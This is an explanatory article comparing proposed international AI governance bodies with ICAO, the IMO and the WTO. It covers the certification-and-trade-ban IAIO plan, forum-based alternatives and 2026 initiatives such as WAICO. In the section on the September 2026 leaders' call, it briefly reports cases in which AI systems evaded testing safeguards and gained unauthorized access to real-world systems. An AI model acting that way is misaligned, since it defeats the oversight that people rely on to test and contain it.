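# International Bodies Modeled on ICAO, the IMO and the WTO for Harmonizing National AI Rules

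## How aviation, shipping and trade bodies align national rules

Several scholars and governments have proposed an international body to align national rules on artificial intelligence (AI). Their usual models are the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the International Maritime Organization (IMO) and the World Trade Organization (WTO), which already help align national rules on aircraft, ships and traded goods. The aim is to harmonize AI rules, which means making them similar enough that a company meeting one state's rules largely meets the others'.

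A developer can offer an AI model to users in most countries on the day it goes online, but the rules differ from place to place. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 sets risk-based duties across its member states, China requires companies to register many public AI services with its internet regulator, and in the United States individual states have passed much of the legislation. Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, expect country-by-country regulation to leave some jurisdictions with inadequate rules and others with fragmented ones. Harm can also cross borders. Criminals can send AI-written fraudulent messages to people in any country, and someone could release a biological agent far from where an AI system helped to design it. Using a finished model takes much less computing power than building one, so firms and governments in many states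 may gain dangerous capabilities that only a few states can create.

### Coordination as one model among seven

*International AI Institutions* (Maas and Villalobos, 2023) reviews 49 proposals for new AI institutions and sorts them by function into seven models. Some of the proposed bodies would build scientific consensus, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does, and others would build political consensus and shared norms. Three other models cover emergency response, joint research, and the distribution of AI's benefits. The last two, "coordination of policy and regulation" and "enforcement of standards or restrictions", deal most directly with binding rules.

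ICAO, the IMO and the WTO all belong to the coordination model in Maas and Villalobos's review, which lists five possible functions for such bodies. A coordinating body may regulate a technology in some detail and require states to apply the regulations at home. It may help states carry out policies they have already agreed, or focus on harmonizing their existing policies. It may certify that industries or whole jurisdictions meet certain standards. In some cases it also monitors and enforces compliance. A body doesn't have to perform all five functions, and ICAO, the IMO and the WTO combine them in very different proportions.

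An enforcement body aims to prevent the production, spread or irresponsible use of something dangerous. Its tools include bans, export-control lists, licenses and registers of key materials. The standard example is the safeguards department of the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. A coordinating body instead assumes that people will keep flying, shipping and trading, and works on the rules for doing so. The two models overlap. Maas and Villalobos list monitoring under both and cite the atomic agency as an example of both.

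### ICAO: common standards and outside checks on the regulator

Governments signed the Convention on International Civil Aviation, or Chicago Convention, on December 7, 1944. It created ICAO, which now has 193 member states. Each state has one vote in ICAO's Assembly, which elects a Council of 36 states. The Council adopts the technical rules.

In Article 37 of the Chicago Convention, the member states promise to work toward "the highest practicable degree of uniformity" in their aviation regulations. Under the same article, ICAO adopts Standards and Recommended Practices (SARPs) on matters such as pilot licensing, airworthiness, air traffic control and accident investigation. ICAO's *Formulation and Implementation of Standards and Recommended Practices*, a paper for its 2013 Assembly, defines a standard as a specification whose uniform application is necessary for safety or regularity, and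 to which states "will conform". Uniform application of a recommended practice is only desirable, and states "will endeavour to conform". ICAO manages more than 12,000 SARPs, most of them in the convention's 19 annexes, and usually takes about two years to adopt a proposal.

Technical panels first work on a proposed ICAO annex or amendment, and the Air Navigation Commission, a group of experts appointed by the Council, reviews it. ICAO consults the member states, and the Council then votes. Article 90 requires two-thirds of the Council's members to approve the text, which then goes to every member state. It takes effect within three months, or after a longer period if the Council sets one, unless a majority of all member states register their disapproval, so a state that does not respond is treated as consenting. No parliament has to ratify an amendment for it to become part of the international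 rules, although a government may still have to change its own law to apply it.

A state cannot block an ICAO standard on its own, but it can depart from one without permission. Under Article 38, a state that finds full compliance impracticable, or considers a different rule necessary, must notify ICAO of the difference immediately. If the standard is amended, the state must give notice within sixty days of the amendment's adoption. The Council then tells all other states, so that airlines and regulators know where national practice differs.

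A country can keep rules weaker than ICAO's standards, but other countries then don't have to accept the certificates and licenses it issues under them. Article 33 of the convention obliges states to recognize one another's airworthiness certificates and crew licenses only if the requirements behind them equal or exceed the ICAO minimum. If a certificate carries a note that the aircraft or its crew falls short of a standard, Article 40 allows international flights only with the permission of the states they enter.

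Since 1999 ICAO has run mandatory safety audits, under its Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme, to check whether states apply the standards they have accepted. The auditors examine the state's aviation authority, not its airlines, using a long list of protocol questions. ICAO's 2024 audit of Mexico, for instance, covered eight areas: legislation, organization, personnel licensing, aircraft operations, airworthiness, accident investigation, air navigation services and aerodromes. The audited state then draws up a corrective action plan. If auditors find that a state lets an operator fly without meeting minimum requirements, and that this creates an immediate risk, ICAO declares a "significant safety concern". ICAO publishes the concern if the state does not resolve it in time, but it cannot ground the state's airlines.

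### How US assessments give the standards force

A state with a large aviation market can press other countries to meet ICAO's standards in ways that ICAO cannot. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up its own program for assessing foreign regulators in August 1992. According to the FAA's *International Aviation Safety Assessments (IASA) Program*, the assessments cover a country's ability to adhere to international standards, not the ability of individual airlines. The FAA uses ICAO's minimum standards rather than its own regulations. It assesses every country whose airlines fly to the United States, have applied to do so, or code-share with US carriers, an arrangement in which one airline sells seats on another's flight under its own name and flight number. Countries that pass are placed in Category 1, and those that fail in Category 2.

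FAA staff normally visit the country. In its notice *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program Change*, the FAA reserved the right to supplement its own assessment with other reliable sources, or to replace it with them entirely. The US rating can therefore draw on other people's inspections, but the FAA makes the decision and ICAO has no vote.

Mexico went through the full sequence. Under their 2015 air transport agreement, the United States and Mexico could each request consultations about the other's safety standards and notify the other of findings that its oversight fell below the ICAO minimum. The FAA assessed Mexico's regulator, the Agencia Federal de Aviación Civil (AFAC), virtually on October 19–30, 2020 and February 8–11, 2021. It presented its results in April and announced the downgrade to Category 2 on May 25 in *Federal Aviation Administration Announces Results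 of Mexico's Safety Assessment* (2021).

The announcement gave the grounds only in general terms. Mexico's federal audit office, the Auditoría Superior de la Federación, later went through all 28 findings in *Desempeño de la Agencia Federal de Aviación Civil en la Regulación*. The findings help show what certifying a regulator involves, and hardly any concern a particular aircraft. AFAC had been issuing mandatory circulars as if they were national regulations, without drafting them rigorously or consulting the industry much. It had no system for paying technical staff well enough to keep them, and it did not ensure that they stayed up to date. Its surveillance could not reliably catch errors in airline certificates, or show that pilots and controllers met the language requirements of their licenses. The FAA team saw no evidence that AFAC took appropriate action when it did find deficiencies.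 The team also saw a possible conflict of interest, because the same agency investigated accidents, determined their probable cause and imposed penalties.

Mexico had formally accepted ICAO's SARPs, but its aviation agency, AFAC, lacked the staff to put them all into national law. When ICAO proposes an amendment, an AFAC working group compares it with Mexican law and decides which legal instruments need changing. AFAC told the audit office that, by the end of 2021, national rules matched between 77.4% and 90.4% of the content of four sets of amendments from 2018 to 2021. For a fifth set, on personnel licensing, the figure was zero because a government decree was still outstanding. AFAC blamed a shortage of staff, high turnover and a lack of specialists.

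Under Category 2, Mexican airlines could continue their existing services to the United States, under closer FAA scrutiny, but could not add services or routes. US airlines could no longer sell tickets under their own names and codes on Mexican-operated flights. Delta therefore had to take its code off Aeromexico's flights, although Aeromexico could keep its code on Delta's, according to AIN's *FAA Downgrades Mexico's Safety Rating to Category 2* (2021). According to AFAC, airlines also could not register and add new aircraft, and Mexican workshops could not maintain US operators' aircraft. It counted 13 airlines and 222 routes between the two countries affected by the measures.

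The FAA both pressed Mexico to correct the findings and helped it do so. An amended agreement took effect on July 23, 2021 and provided for up to ten five-day visits by FAA specialists. The two agencies broke the corrective work into 97 tasks. They had already closed four findings during the assessment's final discussions, and they closed ten more during the 2021 visits and the last 14 by April 1, 2022. Mexico had meanwhile moved accident investigation from AFAC to the transport ministry. Even so, a practice review in June 2022 found 39 new "non-conformities", and AFAC had to prepare another plan before the formal reassessment.

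Mexico returned to Category 1 on September 14, 2023, according to the FAA's *Federal Aviation Administration Returns Mexico to Highest Aviation Safety Status* (2023), ending a freeze on new routes that had lasted almost 28 months. The three main Mexican airlines held about 27% of the US-Mexico market in the first half of 2023, down from 32% before the downgrade, according to Argus' *Mexico regains top aviation safety rating* (2023). The airlines lost market share because of their regulator's shortcomings, which gave them a reason to want a better regulator.

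### The IMO: silent consent and inspection in port

The IMO, a United Nations agency in London, works mainly through conventions, which bind a state once it has ratified them. The best known is the International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS), whose current version dates from 1974. Others cover collisions, pollution and crew training. Member states propose new conventions and amendments in the organization's main bodies, such as the Maritime Safety Committee. They negotiate the text of a new convention at a diplomatic conference, and it enters into force after enough states have ratified it.

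Ratification is a slow way to update technical rules. Older conventions required a set share of the parties, such as two-thirds, to accept an amendment expressly, and the IMO attributes long delays to that requirement. It responded with tacit acceptance, under which an amendment binds the parties on a set date unless enough of them object. Under SOLAS, the parties adopt an amendment by a two-thirds vote in the enlarged Maritime Safety Committee. For most of the technical annex, the amendment then counts as accepted after two years, or after a shorter period of at least one year if the parties choose. It fails if more than a third of the parties object, or if the objecting parties' merchant fleets together make up at least half of the world's tonnage. The tonnage rule gives states with large shipping registers an influence that no state has in ICAO's procedure. A party that objects in time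 is not bound by the amendment, even when it enters into force for the rest.

The flag state, where the owner has registered the ship, is responsible for applying the rules. It surveys the ship and issues its safety certificates, often through private classification societies. Many owners register ships in countries with which they have no other connection, so a flag state may have little contact with the ships it certifies. It also earns fees from owners who could move to another register.

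Port state control is the second check. Inspectors board a foreign ship in port and look first at its certificates, which they must normally accept. If they have clear grounds to believe that the ship or its equipment does not match the certificates, they inspect it in detail, and they can detain it until the owner has repaired serious defects. Refusing to ratify SOLAS or the main pollution convention does not exempt a state's ships, because both require port states to apply the requirements to ships from non-party states as well, under a rule of "no more favorable treatment".

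Port authorities coordinate this work by region. Under the Paris Memorandum of Understanding of 1982, which covers European and North Atlantic waters, they share inspection results and use a flag's record to help decide which ships to inspect. An owner who chooses a lax flag can expect more inspections and more time in port. This puts indirect pressure on the flag state, much as the Mexican airlines' losses put pressure on AFAC, but here many states apply it, ship by ship, without formally judging the country's regulator.

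The IMO later began similar audits of its member states, which were voluntary from 2006 and became mandatory in 2016. Auditors check whether a state has put the main conventions into national law and whether it meets its duties as a flag, port and coastal state. The state responds to their findings with a corrective action plan. A bad audit does not automatically lead to a loss of access, and port states still decide whether to detain ships.

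### The WTO: limits on national product rules

WTO members negotiated rules on what a government may and may not do when it regulates products that other countries want to sell in its market. The rules for technical requirements are in the Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade (TBT Agreement), in force since 1995. The WTO has no counterpart to the SARPs or SOLAS. It writes no product standards and has no inspectors to certify regulators.

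Suppose a government wants to regulate the fire safety of electric heaters. It must not treat imported heaters less favorably than similar domestic ones, or those from one member less favorably than those from another. The regulation must serve a legitimate objective, such as safety, environmental protection, national security or the prevention of deceptive practices, and restrict trade no more than that objective requires. If a relevant international standard exists or is close to completion, the government must base its regulation on that standard.

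WTO agreements make voluntary standards written by experts a benchmark in trade law. Under the TBT Agreement, the WTO presumes that a regulation creates no unnecessary obstacle to trade if it serves one of the objectives named in the agreement and follows the international standard. A complainant has to prove otherwise. The TBT Agreement does not say which organizations' standards count, but the WTO's agreement on food safety and animal and plant health names the Codex Alimentarius Commission. Maas and Villalobos classify Codex as a norm-setting body because nobody can enforce its food standards directly.

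The exception is wide. A government may set aside an international standard that would be ineffective or inappropriate for its objective, for instance because of climate, geography or basic technological problems. Members may also choose a higher level of protection than the standard offers. If a government departs from an international standard or regulates where none exists, and its rule is likely to affect trade significantly, it must notify the other members of the draft and give them time to comment. In urgent cases involving safety, health or national security, it can act first and notify them afterward. The agreement also encourages members to accept foreign regulations as equivalent to their own, even when the wording differs, and to recognize foreign test results. These rules apply to goods. Services fall under another WTO agreement with looser rules on domestic regulation, and an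 AI model that customers reach online may well count as a service.

Members settle many complaints in the TBT committee. If they cannot, the complaining government can start a formal dispute; a company has to persuade its government to bring one. The two sides first consult, normally for up to 60 days. A panel, usually of three people, then hears the case and decides whether the measure breaks the agreement. The members designed the system so that either side could appeal on points of law to a standing Appellate Body. Panel and appeal reports become binding unless every member present, including the winner, agrees to reject them, so the losing state has no veto.

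The loser of a WTO dispute gets a reasonable period to bring its measure into line with WTO rules. If it fails and the parties cannot agree on compensation, the complainant may ask for authorization to retaliate, typically by raising tariffs on the loser's exports. The retaliation must not exceed the trade damage, and arbitrators set the amount if the parties disagree. Parts of this system have failed at times, as have parts of the aviation and shipping regimes.

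ICAO and the IMO set minimum requirements, which put pressure on states that regulate too little. A WTO complaint, by contrast, usually challenges a regulation for restricting trade too much. The WTO's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade does not require governments to regulate AI at all.

### The Financial Action Task Force

Proposals for AI also borrow from the Financial Action Task Force, which the Group of Seven set up in 1989 to combat money laundering. It has no founding treaty, and its 40 Recommendations are soft law, which states are expected but not legally bound to follow. Teams from other governments evaluate a country's laws and how well they work. Three times a year the task force updates two public lists. One names countries under increased monitoring, which have agreed to fix their weaknesses by set dates. The other names high-risk countries, for which the task force calls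 on all states to require stricter checks and, in the worst cases, countermeasures. Banks and investors also read the lists, so a listed country may face slower foreign payments and more expensive credit. Trager and colleagues name the task force, along with ICAO and the IMO, as a source for their plan to certify states' regulation of AI.

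## The case for a new organization that certifies national AI regulators

In 2023, Trager and colleagues set out the most detailed plan of this kind, for an International AI Organization (IAIO). Governments would agree on minimum standards for regulating AI, and the IAIO would check whether each state's laws and regulator met them. States that passed would restrict their AI trade with states that had not. The plan concentrates on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, which can pose serious risks to public safety. It leaves out military and intelligence systems, partly because arms control is slow and often fails, and partly because private companies lead AI development. In 2022, US companies invested about $47 billion in AI and the US government about $3 billion.

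A government that regulates strictly on its own may lose business to a laxer one, so each has a reason to weaken its rules. A common minimum standard would reduce that pressure. Companies under strict rules would also want foreign rivals to face the same ones, and an accident anywhere could turn the public against the whole industry, as Chernobyl and Fukushima did for nuclear power. States could share standards for preventing mass harm without agreeing on everything else. The European Union and the United States, for instance, could keep their different privacy laws.

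### Why certify states and not companies

In some industries, such as forestry, outside auditors certify individual companies. Trager and colleagues prefer to certify states, chiefly to protect AI companies' trade secrets. Some safety tests only require sending a model questions and reading its answers, but others require access to the model's internal parameters or its training environment. An international inspector with that access could learn algorithms, data preparation methods and other secrets, and pass them to a rival state. Trager and colleagues think such leaks would be likely if an international body inspected the leading companies, and they note that some states are believed to have used the International Atomic Energy Agency to learn nuclear secrets.

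Under the IAIO, American and Chinese officials would each examine their own country's companies. The national regulator would act as a "firewall," keeping technical details from the international staff. The IAIO would examine the state's laws and its capacity to enforce them. It would probably also assess results, much as the Financial Action Task Force checks 11 "immediate outcomes." Mexico's downgrade showed that auditors can find a great deal this way without inspecting the product. But an AI regulator's hardest task is to judge whether a new model is dangerous. Without access to the model, the IAIO could confirm that a competent agency had run the tests, but could not repeat them.

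The standards could also reveal secrets. If a company finds a way to train equally capable models with a tenth of the computing power, any threshold based on computing power should fall, but the company's government may not want to explain why. The atomic agency faced a similar problem with national intelligence, and handled it with nondisclosure agreements and private briefings for its director general and a few staff. A government could also recommend an AI standard to the IAIO without giving the technical basis, but other states would then have less reason to accept it. Trager and colleagues expect such procedures to reduce the problem but not solve it. They also note that many useful standards, such as a test of whether a model will give instructions for terrorism, reveal little.

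National regulators can also act faster because they can penalize a company directly, whereas the atomic agency refers violations to the UN Security Council, where politics can delay a response. Small states might not be able to afford a capable AI regulator, so the IAIO would monitor their companies on request and leave any penalties to the home government. In support of outside monitoring, the paper quotes Hans Blix, a former head of the atomic agency, who compared its inspections to those of an elevator company and said that a sign saying the owner had inspected the elevator might be less credible. The comparison also exposes a weakness in the main design, because a government with leading AI companies would inspect those companies itself.

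### Licenses for models, companies and data centers

Trager and colleagues sketch one set of standards that the IAIO could require states to adopt. It has three kinds of license:

- **Frontier models.** A developer would need a license for any model that takes more than a set amount of computation to train, for example 10²⁴ operations. Before training began, it would tell the regulator about its methods, data and hardware. The developer or a third party would assess the model's risks, and the regulator would check that the training really ran on the declared hardware. After release, the regulator would control access to the model and require protection against theft and dangerous modification.
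- **AI companies.** A company that trains models above a set amount of computation would have to show that its systems were secure, that it followed guidance on sharing models, and that it had obeyed earlier rules.
- **Data centers.** Operators with more than, say, 1,000 data-center-quality chips would account for every such chip they bought and report customers who trained frontier models. They could not rent computing power to unlicensed companies or projects.

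States would add liability rules to penalize developers who broke the standards. The IAIO could also keep a register of who owns specialized AI chips and where they are, which would help it spot a state that was overlooking a large project.

The two suggested thresholds, 10²⁴ operations and 1,000 chips, are illustrations from 2023, and the largest AI projects now far exceed both. The thresholds were roughly consistent with each other in 2023. A leading chip of that year could perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so 1,000 of them running at 40% of that speed would reach 10²⁴ operations in about a month. Outside estimates put the training of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, at about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, already 20 times the suggested threshold. Estimates for the largest training runs of 2025 reach about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, or 500 times the threshold, and the biggest data centers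 now hold hundreds of thousands of chips.

Today the same thresholds would catch many models and data centers that are far from the frontier. Trager and colleagues expected regulators to adjust the computation threshold. Regulators would have to raise it to license only the most advanced models, but lower it to keep catching models with a given dangerous ability, because training such a model takes less and less computation. Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) wrote in *International Institutions for Advanced AI* that computing costs for a fixed level of performance fall roughly tenfold every two years.

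### Enforcement through trade

The IAIO would have no power to punish anyone. Instead, as in aviation, participating states would apply pressure by making certification a condition of trade. They would first ban imports of products whose supply chains include AI from uncertified states. The ban would cover a chatbot from an uncertified state, and also a machine that engineers had designed with the help of a model from one.

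Participating states would then stop exporting advanced chips, and perhaps AI models and products, to uncertified states. They could still refuse to sell to certified states for other reasons. Existing export-control groups for missile, nuclear, chemical and biological technology offer a model. Their members share information about sensitive sales and have a "no undercut" policy, so that a buyer refused by one member cannot simply go to another.

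Finally, the IAIO could require states to put these trade restrictions into their own law before it certified them. This rule addresses a free-rider problem. A state that punishes a rule-breaker loses money and goodwill, so each state would rather leave the punishment to others, and often nobody does it. Under the rule, a state that failed to enforce the restrictions would risk its own certification and its access to other markets. Enforcement would become the default, and states that wanted to stop would have to agree with one another to change the rule.

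A made-up case shows how the parts would work together. Arden is a large, certified state that imports much of its AI. Boria has a leading AI developer but refuses to license it. Corland is undecided. Its companies sell Arden $3 billion of hospital software a year, built with a Borian model that saves them $200 million a year.

1. **Arden bans products that contain AI from uncertified states.** Corland's companies must give up either the Borian model or their sales to Arden, so they switch. What Corland's government must do depends on how Arden writes the ban. Trager and colleagues describe it in one place as a requirement that any AI used in a product come from a certified state, which the switch would satisfy. Elsewhere they speak of trading AI goods only with certified states, and then Corland would need certification too.
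2. **Certified states restrict chip exports.** Corland cannot buy advanced chips for a planned data center, and Boria's developer struggles to get them for its next model. Corland applies for certification.
3. **The IAIO applies the enforcement rule.** Without it, Corland could pass the audit, sell freely to Arden and still let its own hospitals buy cheap Borian products. With it, Corland must ban them as well. Boria's developer has now lost two markets and has a reason to ask its government for a licensing system.
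4. **Arden changes its mind.** A new government wants the cheap Borian model and leaves the system. Corland no longer needs certification to sell to Arden, but its companies are still giving up $200 million a year. Unless the chip supply matters more, Corland leaves too.

The paper acknowledges this last danger: the exit of a few key markets, or even one, could set off a chain of departures and leave at best a weaker agreement under which members are merely asked to enforce the restrictions. The stronger version would also take more political will to launch.

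To show that such systems can work, Trager and colleagues cite a study linking trade provisions to more effective treaties, along with figures from aviation and finance. Civil aviation had 41 accidents in 1944, when governments founded ICAO, and 23 in 2019, although the number of passengers had grown many thousandfold. The share of countries complying with the Financial Action Task Force's recommendations rose from 36% in 2012 to 76% in 2022. Neither comparison isolates the institution's effect. Aircraft, engines and navigation improved enormously after 1944, and a country can adopt the recommended laws without reducing money laundering. Trager and colleagues concede that money laundering is hard to measure.

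### Whether the import bans would be lawful

The trade restrictions would have to comply with WTO rules, to the extent that those rules cover AI. Trager and colleagues conclude in an appendix that they probably would. WTO agreements on goods and services let governments restrict trade when necessary to protect life or health, provided the measure is not arbitrary discrimination or disguised protectionism. The IAIO could also supply the international standards that the Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade favors. A security exception also allows action that a government "considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests".

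A government relying on the health exception might have to pass a four-part "necessity test" covering the importance of the interest at stake, how much the measure helps protect it, how far the measure restricts trade, and whether a less restrictive alternative is reasonably available. According to the paper, the dangers of AI would easily satisfy the first part and help to justify a severe restriction. The second and fourth parts would depend on the details of the ban. The paper argues that a ban based on agreed international standards would probably pass if it really reduces the risks.

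The fourth part looks harder than they suggest. An IAIO ban would exclude even a safe model if its home state lacked certification, and that state could argue that importers should test the model instead. The WTO faced a similar question when the United States banned shrimp from countries that it had not certified as protecting sea turtles. In 1998 the Appellate Body ruled against how the ban was applied, partly because the United States required other countries to adopt essentially the same program as its own and excluded shrimp caught with turtle-safe nets in uncertified countries. The Appellate Body upheld the revised ban in 2001, after the United States had begun to accept different programs of comparable effectiveness and had made serious efforts to negotiate. An IAIO ban would therefore be more likely to survive a WTO challenge if states could meet the standards in different ways and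 had a fair opportunity to join.

The security exception is a less certain defense than its wording suggests. It covers measures like these only in time of war or another emergency in international relations, and a WTO panel ruled in 2019 that panels may review whether such an emergency exists.

### Who would run the organization

Trager and colleagues doubt whether the IAIO should be a UN agency like ICAO. The five permanent members of the Security Council broadly agree on keeping air travel safe and stopping the spread of nuclear weapons, but their interests in AI differ more, and some may hope to learn about their rivals' companies. Trager and colleagues therefore also consider an independent nonprofit and a public-private partnership. They note that ICANN, the nonprofit that manages the internet's domain names, did not need a treaty. The IAIO might not need one either, since its force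 would come from national trade laws.

The board would include states with frontier AI companies, states without them, technical experts and civil society groups. The main difficulty is deciding how much power to give the leading AI states. They may not join if they have no special influence, but other states will distrust a body that the leaders control. Two options are weighted votes and permanent seats. A third is to reserve seats for the most advanced states, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does. Its outgoing board gives ten seats on the next board to the members most advanced in nuclear technology, so the seats can change hands as capabilities change. However, reserved seats would let the states with the most at stake in an audit help govern the body that conducts it.

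Trager and colleagues wanted governments to use a global summit to start the process and to settle the organization's structure within six months. The Chicago Convention, which 52 governments negotiated in about a month, was a precedent. The first AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, produced a voluntary declaration but no such organization.

Under the proposal, a small group of states could also begin in parallel and admit others later. Like-minded governments can decide faster and trust one another with sensitive information. If the small group looks likely to go ahead anyway, other states have more reason to compromise on a global agreement. But states outside the group may reject standards they had no part in writing. The proposal treats the two approaches as compatible, with a global minimum for all states and stricter rules within the group.

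### Other designs

Ho and colleagues describe a broader "Advanced AI Governance Organization". Trager, Ho and Allison Carnegie, a political scientist at Columbia University, worked on both papers, and the IAIO is in effect a detailed version of the same idea. The organization would set international standards and help states apply them. It might also monitor compliance, depending on how strongly states were tempted to undercut one another. In the lightest form of monitoring, states would report on themselves, as they do under the Paris climate agreement. A stricter form would audit national regulators, as ICAO does, and the strictest would detect and inspect large data centers. Import bans are one of several possible incentives to join. Members might also be rewarded with access to advanced AI or computing power, whereas the IAIO relies mainly on penalizing states that stay out.

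Rumman Chowdhury, who also co-wrote that paper, has made a more radical proposal. She called in *WIRED* for a global body to govern generative AI, arguing that no single government, company or civil society group can handle the disruptions, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *AI Desperately Needs Global Oversight* (2023). As *International AI Institutions* summarizes the plan, the body would take advice from industry but make decisions that bind companies, and it could order changes to a model or halt its use. All companies that create or use generative AI would fund the body unconditionally.

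Such a body could stop a dangerous model even if the developer's own government was unwilling to act, which the IAIO could not do. But governments would have to give its orders legal force on their territory, a much larger transfer of power than accepting an audit. Its staff would probably also need to see inside the models they judged, which would bring back the risk of leaks.

The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) proposes another design, a platform with a mandate from the UN General Assembly. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences led the work with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge, a co-author of the IAIO plan. The platform would set standards, have some oversight powers and draw partly on ICAO's system of rules. International conventions could gradually make its requirements binding. The platform's supporters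 would publicly assess how well countries kept their commitments and link violations to countries' international reputations.

The World Internet Conference's report criticizes export controls and exclusive rules made by "small cliques" of countries. An IAIO that began as a club and withheld chips from outsiders would involve both. Most of the report's writing group came from Chinese institutions, so the criticism suggests that a small Western club might find it hard to bring China in later.

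### The September 2026 call for control of frontier AI

On September 21, 2026, a group of leaders headed by those of Norway and Finland published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* on the Finnish president's website. They cited recent cases in which AI systems had evaded testing safeguards and gained unauthorized access to real-world systems. The leaders asked companies for transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation. They asked governments to coordinate common standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also asked UN members to build on existing mechanisms and "explore creating an international institution" that would set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crossed certain capability thresholds.

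The list on that date has signatories from 20 countries, including Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates, and the president of the European Commission. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries a day later, possibly because both the president and the prime minister of Finland had signed. The United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India had not signed by then, but the call remained open to other leaders. The signatories include large markets that could restrict imports, but not the United States and China, which have the most advanced AI industries.

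The leaders did not say whether the institution would verify companies' conduct, models' properties or national regulators' work. They also did not specify which capabilities would trigger a meeting, who would decide that a model had those capabilities, or what states would do once they met. Their text mentions neither certification nor any trade penalty for countries that do not join.

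## The case for lighter coordination without a certifying authority

Other scholars want to coordinate national AI rules without having an international body certify states. Some would begin with a forum that issues recommendations. Others would coordinate the organizations that already work on AI, or connect the national institutes that test models. All of these approaches lack the IAIO's main tool, which is the loss of trade for states that fall short.

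### Starting with a forum and soft law

Erdélyi and Goldsmith (2020), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Proposal for a Global Solution*, describe an intergovernmental organization that would start small. Erdélyi, a legal scholar, and Goldsmith, a computer scientist, first proposed it in 2018. It shares the name International AI Organization with the certifying IAIO, but the two have little else in common. Their organization would bring together governments, companies and academics and publish nonbinding recommendations, guidelines and standards.

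The design comes from a comparison of binding and flexible rules, which defines hard law as precise, legally binding and subject to a third party with authority to interpret and enforce it. The WTO agreements meet all three conditions. Soft law, such as the Financial Action Task Force's recommendations, fails to meet at least one. Hard law makes states' promises more credible because breaking them has more serious consequences, and it saves states from renegotiating the same points. But it restricts governments more, takes longer to agree and is harder to change. Governments can adopt soft law without ratifying it and revise it easily, though they can also ignore it more easily.

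Erdélyi and Goldsmith then apply six trade-offs to AI:

| Choice for the founders | Reasons for a formal, binding arrangement | Reasons for a flexible one |
|---|---|---|
| Binding commitments or loose cooperation | No state can escape AI's effects, and violations are hard to detect | Nobody can foresee the effects, and states disagree on basic ethical questions |
| Delegated authority or state autonomy | Shifts in power give states reasons to cheat, and one state's policy affects others | Military AI and some data mining touch national security |
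| Shared or closely held information | States need information to check that others comply with a treaty | States rarely share what they know about decisive technologies |
| Low costs later or low costs now | Standard procedures save effort once states know what they want | Powerful states disagree, yet harmful uses call for a quick response |
| Large or minimal administration | Binding rules for many members require oversight and dispute settlement | The founders must first settle the purpose, membership and agenda |
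| Managing routine or uncertainty | Formal bodies handle recurring problems well | AI is new and changes unpredictably |

Erdélyi and Goldsmith find it "hard to escape the conclusion" that a body able to make law, settle disputes and enforce its decisions would suit AI better in the long run. They still advise starting informally, because governments will not hand over such powers before they agree on what the organization is for, who belongs to it and what it should regulate. Starting this way would give governments time to learn about the technology and settle some of their differences. A neutral host country would help limit political conflict.

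A forum of this kind lacks certification's outside check on national regulators and its penalty for failing that check. A government could endorse every guideline and change nothing at home. Erdélyi and Goldsmith accept that weaker compliance is soft law's main defect, but think the flexibility more than compensates. They add that informal arrangements sometimes become formal. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), a fairly loose arrangement that governments signed in 1947, grew into the WTO, but not until 1995, which is a discouraging timetable for AI. Other bodies have stayed informal and still influenced national rules. In the Basel Committee, for example, banking supervisors agree on how much capital banks should hold.

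They also object to forcing rules on weaker countries, because they think coercion destroys a rule's legitimacy, so that domestic opponents soon block it or make it merely symbolic. Mexico's experience doesn't fit this well, since its regulator fixed the problems the FAA found under US pressure. But Mexico had already accepted the ICAO standards behind those findings. The objection is stronger against an import ban on AI, which would press some countries to adopt standards they had not agreed to.

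One argument for lighter coordination has weakened since 2020. The argument was that governments should start talking before they passed diverging laws, which would be politically difficult to undo. The European Union, China and several US states have since passed AI laws, so a new forum would have to reconcile existing laws as well as advise governments that have none.

By 2020 Erdélyi and Goldsmith no longer insisted on a new organization, and thought creating one would do harm if an existing body could take the role. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, had adopted AI principles in 2019 and had just opened a policy observatory. It could offer an informal forum backed by an established organization, but would need a way to represent the rest of the world. UNESCO, the UN's educational, scientific and cultural agency, already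 had nearly universal membership. Erdélyi and Goldsmith also considered a roundtable in Dubai, which might attract countries that distrust Western-led talks because it is outside the West.

### The World AI Cooperation Organization

Six years later, a new organization did appear, on China's initiative. On July 16, 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), according to *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. The signatories included Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan and Laos. The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* also lists Brazil, Serbia, Belarus, Cuba and Venezuela among the founding members. Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam signed on July 31, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign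 Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026).

In *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*, 曹 and 孙 (2026) reported for Xinhua that by November 9 the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization had 38 founding members and China had become the first to ratify the agreement. China's foreign ministry spokesman was still speaking of preparations and of bringing the organization into operation. The spokesman said it would focus on practical cooperation and capacity building for the Global South.

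The founding agreement makes WAICO an independent intergovernmental organization that promotes cooperation and "global governance" on AI and seeks to keep the technology beneficial, safe and fair. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) also lists wider access to AI technologies and services as an objective. In its account of the signing, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs mentioned no power to make binding rules, harmonize national laws or certify regulators, and did not describe WAICO's organs or voting rules. "Global governance" could eventually cover some rule-making, but the stated priorities are closer to development aid than to ICAO's work.

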